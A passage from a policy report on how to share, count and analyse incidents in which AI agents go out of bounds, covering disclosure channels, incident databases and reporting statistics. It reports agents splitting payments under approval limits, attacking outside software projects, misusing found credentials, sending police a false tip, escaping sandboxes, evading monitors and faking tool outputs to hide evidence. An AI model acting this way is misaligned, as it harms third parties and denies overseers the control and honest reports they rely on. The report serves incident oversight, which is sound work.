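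Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. This is more realistic than it used to be, since METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. A non-profit would still depend on the developer for access, and the developer could decline to renew the agreement after a harsh report.

Long stays create a different conflict of interest, because an evaluator who has spent months approving a monitor is badly placed to investigate why it failed. The embedded evaluator could preserve the evidence and help reconstruct events, much as parties do in an NTSB investigation, while a separate team determines the cause.

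Anthropic acknowledges that standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are still unsettled. Until they are settled, each agreement should at least guarantee that the evaluator may publish, without the developer's approval, a list of what it asked to see but could not.

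## Warning others and finding patterns across reports

A thorough investigation can take months, but other organisations running the same model may need to act within hours. Suppose an update causes the invoice agent to split large payments so that each part stays under the approval limit. Other companies using the agent need to know at once to apply the limit to each invoice's total. Finding out whether this model splits payments more often than competing models is a separate task that requires many reports and a count of runs.

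A single report can be enough to justify a warning. If checking a setting takes two hours and prevents damage that would take 400 hours to repair, the check is worthwhile whenever the chance of damage exceeds 0.5%. Publishing a comparison of two models requires more evidence than that. A body that does both should therefore send warnings before anyone has established the cause, mark them as provisional, and hold its statistics to a stricter standard. It also has to be selective, because the Frontier Model Forum cautions in its May 2026 issue brief that information without context or priority burdens recipients with noise.

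### Giving each flaw a number

Software makers and security researchers assign each publicly known flaw a number in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each entry describes the flaw and lists the product versions it affects. EchoLeak, the flaw that let a malicious email extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, is CVE-2025-32711. Everyone who writes about a flaw can use the same number, and a hospital's IT staff can compare new entries with a list of the software they run.

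The system suited EchoLeak because Microsoft could name the product and repair it. It is less suited to an agent that goes out of bounds on its own. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, points out that such a case has no vulnerability to number and no signature (a fixed trace that security software can search for). If Mythos 5 attacked another software project, it would probably write different code and invent different people. The list of affected versions would also be hard to fill in. OpenAI's agents became over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure under the public ChatGPT's settings, so an entry would have to specify the settings as well as the model.

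A stable name would still be useful. The security vendor Enkrypt AI promotes its *Agent Incident Registry* as a CVE for agent incidents. The registry separates cases in which an agent actually harmed someone from those in which a researcher showed that it could. Numbering recurring behaviours as well as single events might help operators more. An entry for "uses a login credential that it found" could list the models in which evaluators have seen this, the conditions, how often it happened in replays and which precautions worked. Operators would consult the entry for precautions rather than a patch. It would have to stay open because the behaviour may return in the next model.

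### Telling the maker before the public

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a software flaw tells its maker privately, and the two agree on when to make it public. Ninety days is a common limit. The delay gives the maker time to prepare a patch before attackers learn of the flaw.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA handles such cases on a platform called VINCE. In July 2026 the White House announced an additional clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to deal with the many flaws that AI models now find. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials wanted to stop companies from wasting effort on the same flaws. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, Gold Eagle takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates, then opens a VINCE case for each one that qualifies.

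Existing systems for reporting software flaws are under strain. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says that the maintainers of cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, stopped paying for reports after poor and AI-assisted submissions overwhelmed them. It also cites a Google estimate that, on average, attackers now exploit flaws seven days before a patch is available. A Microsoft adviser quoted in ITPro's *How AI is impacting security risk and governance* says that the number of published CVEs rose by 51% in about two months. An exchange for agent incidents could be similarly overwhelmed if operators used AI to write reports and nobody checked them.

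Gold Eagle covers software flaws, not an agent's decision to use them. A long delay before disclosure also makes less sense for behaviour, because retraining a model may take months and in the meantime only operators can reduce the risk, for example by withholding credentials or closing a network connection. The people affected and the developer should hear immediately, and other operators within days, with a precaution they can apply. The exact method can stay private for longer. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that customers' safety should come first, which may mean telling users before the public.

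Some of the people at risk have no connection with AI companies. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had left messages for one another on ten more websites, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site and the personal sites of Polish technology workers. The agents had posted or edited text there without hacking the sites, so there was no flaw to patch. The teacher also would not belong to an industry sharing scheme. If an operator logs the addresses its agents visit, it can find the sites' owners and write to them directly.

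### Sharing centres and handling labels

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), which Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* describes as a central hub for sectors such as water, finance and healthcare. If criminals attack one bank, that bank can send the centre the internet addresses they used, and other banks can block those addresses the same day.

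This works for agents when an incident leaves a fixed trace. In Irregular's case, the invented company matched a real domain, and a message naming that domain would have let every evaluator search its own logs for it. In AISI's case, other agents reused the accounts that the agents had created, so a list of those accounts would have helped GitHub and later evaluators. But the list wouldn't have identified an agent that tried the same thing with new accounts. To catch that, a centre would have to share rules, such as an alert on any connection to the public internet from a test meant to be offline, or transcripts that members could use to test their monitors.

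Senders can restrict who sees a warning with a Traffic Light Protocol label. Red means only the named recipients may read it. Amber allows recipients to share it with those who need to know in their own organisation and its clients. Amber with the word "strict" excludes the clients. Green allows sharing within the wider community, and clear allows publication. The labels depend on trust and have no legal force of their own.

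These labels are easy to apply to agent incidents because they don't require a patch or a signature. But a label that is too strict can keep a warning from people who need it. If an evaluator sent a developer a warning about a faulty exercise and labelled it amber, the developer could not pass it on to another evaluator that it employs. The sender can avoid this by writing a precaution that everyone can read and a separate, restricted account of the incident.

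Handling labels also don't restrict how recipients use the information. A company could follow the label on a report of how agents evaded a monitor and still let the report into the training data of its next model, which might then learn the technique. An exchange for agent incidents therefore needs to limit use as well as redistribution.

### What became of three US channels

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft memo was still going through the government and that there was no launch date. Nextgov reported that officials didn't want to duplicate what private companies already had. The centre appears not to have launched by November.

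By then the White House had turned to other bodies, including Gold Eagle and the Super Intelligence Force. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, reports that CISA had no visible part in the task force. Experts told Geller that CISA's absence could hamper work with the companies that run power, water and other critical infrastructure. An urgent warning would likely go to those companies, among others, and CISA already has contacts there.

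Even a working AI-ISAC might not cover anomalous behaviour. The Action Plan describes the centre's subject as AI security threats, which suggests attackers. The centre could still be valuable if it accepted reports of agents acting without an attacker and passed warnings to the other centres. An agent's victims may be hospitals or banks, which might not join a centre for AI companies.

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, from January 2025, explains how companies can voluntarily report attacks on AI systems and vulnerabilities in them. It predates the agent incidents of 2026, and the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is now more relevant to uninstructed behaviour. However, that guidance directs reports to NIST and the NSA. A company whose agent broke into a supplier through a software flaw might therefore report the behaviour to those two agencies, report the flaw to CISA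 and send a warning to its sector's centre. Unless someone links all three, they may later look like separate incidents.

The Frontier Model Forum's arrangement is further along. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* dates from March 2025. Its participants are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that they may exchange:

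- weaknesses in models, such as ways of getting past their safeguards;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including the ability to act autonomously.

Unlike the traffic-light labels, the agreement also limits how recipients may use what they learn. They may apply it only to listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models, planning for incidents and improving systems that detect anomalous behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have exchanged vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. The Forum says this has improved members' safety work but doesn't give figures that outsiders could check.

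It is unclear how much anomalous behaviour the three categories cover. An agent that teaches itself to escape a sandbox would probably count under autonomy. An agent that sends the police a false tip shows no dangerous capability and exploits no weakness in a safeguard, so it might not count at all. The Forum's issue brief says that voluntary sharing generally suits near misses better than formal reporting does. If so, the agreement should explicitly include near misses.

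Irregular's incidents would have been a good test of sharing through the Forum, because they involved models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which are all members. After Anthropic discovered its incidents in July, a short message could have prompted the other three to check their own tests. Such a message may have gone out privately. The Forum's February update and May brief both predate these events, so neither would mention it. Irregular and AISI hold many of the records but are not members. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models.

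Forum members can evidently cooperate when they share a commercial interest. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies used the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models by collecting the models' answers. Telling rivals about misconduct by a company's own agent is less attractive. Such reports may also worry lawyers more, since a recent lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, the signatories of September's White House accord agreed to meet regularly about safety standards, which may ease the antitrust concern.

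### What the public collections contain

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018 because companies were repeating one another's mistakes and nobody kept a common record. Its editors group press reports about the same event. The database's *AI agent systems* lists 34 reports under one incident, a suspected Chinese state campaign that used Claude Code for espionage. People directed that campaign, so it was misuse rather than anomalous behaviour, and a count of all the database's entries on agents would mix the two.

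In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that after eight years, companies and governments have not contributed their own data as he had hoped. He blames liability, because a record of harm can become evidence in court. Companies do collect bug reports and user complaints, which he calls "incident analogues". He advises governments to start with security incidents, for which they already have procedures and political support. That would be a practical start, but it would cover an agent's break-in at a company and not its lie to a police force. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define a wider range of incidents and begin with voluntary reporting.

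Other collections use different sources. Software run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gathers incidents from news articles. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has searched publicly available sources, including users' posts, for cases. Such a search can find incidents that no journalist has covered, but a post may leave out the instructions that would explain the agent's behaviour. The number of cases may also rise simply because more people are posting about agents.

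Security vendors also keep lists. PointGuard AI's covers security incidents and demonstrated vulnerabilities. The public index *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* has a broader scope. The table shows how much the totals depend on what each collection includes.

| Collection | What it includes | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| METR's catalogue | Agents that clearly acted against their users' intentions | 44 |
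| Manifold's ledger | Harmful actions by agents that their operators did not intend, July 2025 to September 2026 | 59 |
| PointGuard AI's tracker | Significant AI security incidents in 2025 and 2026 | Nearly 80 |
| *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* | Publicly disclosed security incidents involving generative AI or agents | Over 7,000 |

IT Brew reports that in Manifold's ledger, the median time from an agent's first harmful action to public disclosure was 70 days. Only 12% of the incidents include the exact model and version, details that would show whether two reports concern the same model or whether an update solved the problem.

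Harff, in *An AI agent leaked Instagram and Facebook user data*, describes Manifold's product as software that alerts developers when agents stray, so it helps Manifold's sales if undetected failures seem common. The figures may still be correct, but another organisation should classify the same cases independently.

The 70 days also combine the time a company takes to notice an incident with the time it then takes to publish it. Taking 65 days to notice and 5 to publish would call for a different remedy than the reverse. The median also leaves out incidents that nobody has disclosed. If another 40 incidents from the same period came to light later, each after a longer delay than any in the ledger, the median would move from the ledger's 30th-shortest delay to its 50th-shortest.

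Published cases can also mislead readers about agents' abilities, because cases in which an agent erased the evidence are unlikely to be published. For example, METR observes that none of the agents in its catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. The false tool outputs that Greenblatt found in the Hugging Face transcripts suggest that agents can at least try to erase evidence.

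### How many cases go unreported

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete reports for decades. When a patient reacts badly to a medicine, the doctor can report it to a national agency, but often doesn't recognise the cause or doesn't bother to report it. In *Under-reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The median estimate was that 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

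At the median under-reporting rate of 94%, 30 reports would represent 500 drug reactions. At 82% they would represent about 170, and at 98% they would represent 1,500. An analyst with only the 30 reports could not tell which total was right. Nobody has measured the under-reporting rate for AI agents, and the drug rate can't be used in its place. The drug rate does show that a reporting system can run for decades and still miss most cases.

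Two groups that collect incident reports independently can roughly estimate how many incidents both have missed. Suppose one group finds 40 incidents, the other finds 30, and 6 appear in both sets. The second group has found 6 of the first group's 40, or 15%. If it has also found 15% of all incidents, the total is 30 / 0.15 = 200. Together the groups have found 64, so both have missed 136.

The calculation assumes that every incident is equally likely to reach each collection and that appearing in one doesn't make it more likely to appear in the other. Neither assumption holds for AI agents, because famous cases get into every collection while obscure ones are left out of them all. This inflates the overlap and makes the estimated total too low, so 200 would be closer to a minimum.

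### Comparing the mix of reports

Drug regulators can still learn from incomplete data by comparing what people report about one drug with what they report about others. The usual measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which the example below applies to AI models using invented figures.

| | Credential misuse | Other behaviour | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| All other models | 30 | 570 | 600 |

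Credential misuse accounts for 40 of the 200 reports on model A, a share of 0.20. For the other models it accounts for 30 of 600, or 0.05. The ratio is 0.20 / 0.05 = 4, so credential misuse makes up four times as large a share of the reports on model A as of the reports on the rest. In general, if *a* and *b* are the first row's counts and *c* and *d* the second row's, the ratio is

[*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)].

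The method is robust to uniform under-reporting. If model A's users reported half as often, the top row would fall to 20 and 80, but the share would still be 0.20.

With counts this large, chance is unlikely to explain the ratio, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.6 to 6.2. Stephen Evans and colleagues, who described the method for drugs in 2001, suggested following up any pair with at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and here it is about 42. However, an analyst who checks 20 models for 10 behaviours makes 200 comparisons, and at a 5% threshold about 10 of them will look unusual by chance.

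A ratio of 4 doesn't mean that model A misuses credentials four times as often as the other models. Suppose model A completed 4 million runs in the period and the other models completed 2 million between them. People would then have reported credential misuse in 1 of every 100,000 runs of model A and in 1.5 of every 100,000 runs of the others. Model A would have the lower reported rate, but its ratio would still be 4 because it had few reports of anything else.

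Unrelated reports can also change the ratio. If model A's developer added 200 reports of minor sandbox violations, credential misuse would make up 40 of 400 reports and the ratio would fall to 2, even though model A handled credentials as before. Publicity can raise the ratio, because after a well-known theft of credentials by one model, its users will look for that behaviour and report it more often.

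An analyst can therefore use the ratio to decide where to look. The analyst should then read the 40 reports, which might all come from one customer with a badly configured password store. If they don't, evaluators can give model A and competing models the same tasks, with the same credentials within reach, and count how often each model shows the reported behaviour. Drug regulators can rarely run such a test so quickly, because it would mean giving patients a drug suspected of causing harm.

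### Counting runs as well as incidents

Calculating an incident rate requires knowing how many runs could have produced an incident. In AISI's July tests, 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs were bad (21%), compared with 1 of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). If GPT-5.6 Sol had made only 4 runs, its single bad run would have given it a rate of 25%, higher than that of Mythos 5, although the list of incidents would be the same.

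These rates are also uncertain because there were so few runs. The 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 and about 0.5% to 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both intervals should be wider, because the runs were not independent.

The other five models had no bad runs, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. A model that goes out of bounds in 28% of such runs has about a 5% chance of completing nine without doing so, so these results don't show that any of the five is safer than Mythos 5.

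UK AISI deliberately used permissive conditions, so none of these percentages is a rate for ordinary use. A company with 100,000 runs could not apply the 21% figure and conclude that it had 21,000 incidents.

Dividing incidents by total runs can also mislead. Suppose two models each misuse a credential 100 times in a million runs, but the first came across an unguarded credential in 10,000 runs and the second in 100,000. The first misused the credential in 1% of the runs where it had the opportunity, and the second in 0.1%. A shared database that recorded only incidents and total runs would show the same rate for both. Developers could estimate the number of opportunities from a random sample of transcripts.

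### What a shared database needs

Analysts can combine reports only if organisations describe incidents in the same way. A database would need a few common fields, above all the exact model version, the kind of behaviour, the conditions, how it was detected, and whether anyone was harmed. A field for the cause should accept "unknown". Categories will change as agents do, so editors should keep the original descriptions in order to reclassify old cases. Otherwise, old behaviour will look new when it gets its own category.

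Removing duplicates can change a conclusion. Suppose the 40 reports of credential misuse by model A describe only 10 incidents, each reported by the developer, the operator, the victim and a journalist. Without the 30 duplicates, model A has 10 cases among 170 reports, or 5.9%. The ratio falls from 4 to about 1.2, which would not justify further investigation.

The database should link reports of the same incident under one incident number and keep all of them, since the victim's report may include information missing from the developer's. Matching works best on facts that several parties can see, such as the time of an action and the system it reached. Staff at a confidential exchange would have to match reports before removing those details. Software can suggest matches, as Gold Eagle does for software flaws, but people should check them, because two developers' agents may attack the same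 target on the same day for unrelated reasons.

Developers would also have to supply run counts, broken down by model version and by whether the run was a test or ordinary use. They may object that these figures reveal how well their products are selling, but ranges would be enough for most purposes. If a developer says only that a model was run between 1 and 2 million times, its rate of reported anomalies is uncertain by a factor of two, and an analyst could still recognise a tenfold difference between models. Operators who run open models on their own machines would have to contribute counts themselves, and many probably won't, so comparisons involving those models will remain weak.

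People who file reports need to hear what came of them. A police officer who reports a strange tip and gets no answer has little reason to report another. The database's operators could give every reporter a case number, and later tell them whether others had seen the same thing and what anyone had done about it. Confidential reporters could look this up by case number without giving a name. These answers would also improve the data, because a reporter who learns that an agent was the cause knows what to look for next time.

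Finally, somebody has to check that fixes work. SAFE's draft asks members for an update on repairs within 90 days, but this update would be the company's own account. A database should show whether the developer has announced a fix, whether an outsider has tested it, and whether the behaviour returned afterwards.

The amount of testing a fix needs depends on how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 started its GitHub attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays. If a fix had changed nothing, three replays in a row without an attack would happen about 0.5% of the time. Rarer behaviour takes far more replays to rule out. Evaluators should also vary the exercise, because a model may have learned to avoid one target and still attack another.
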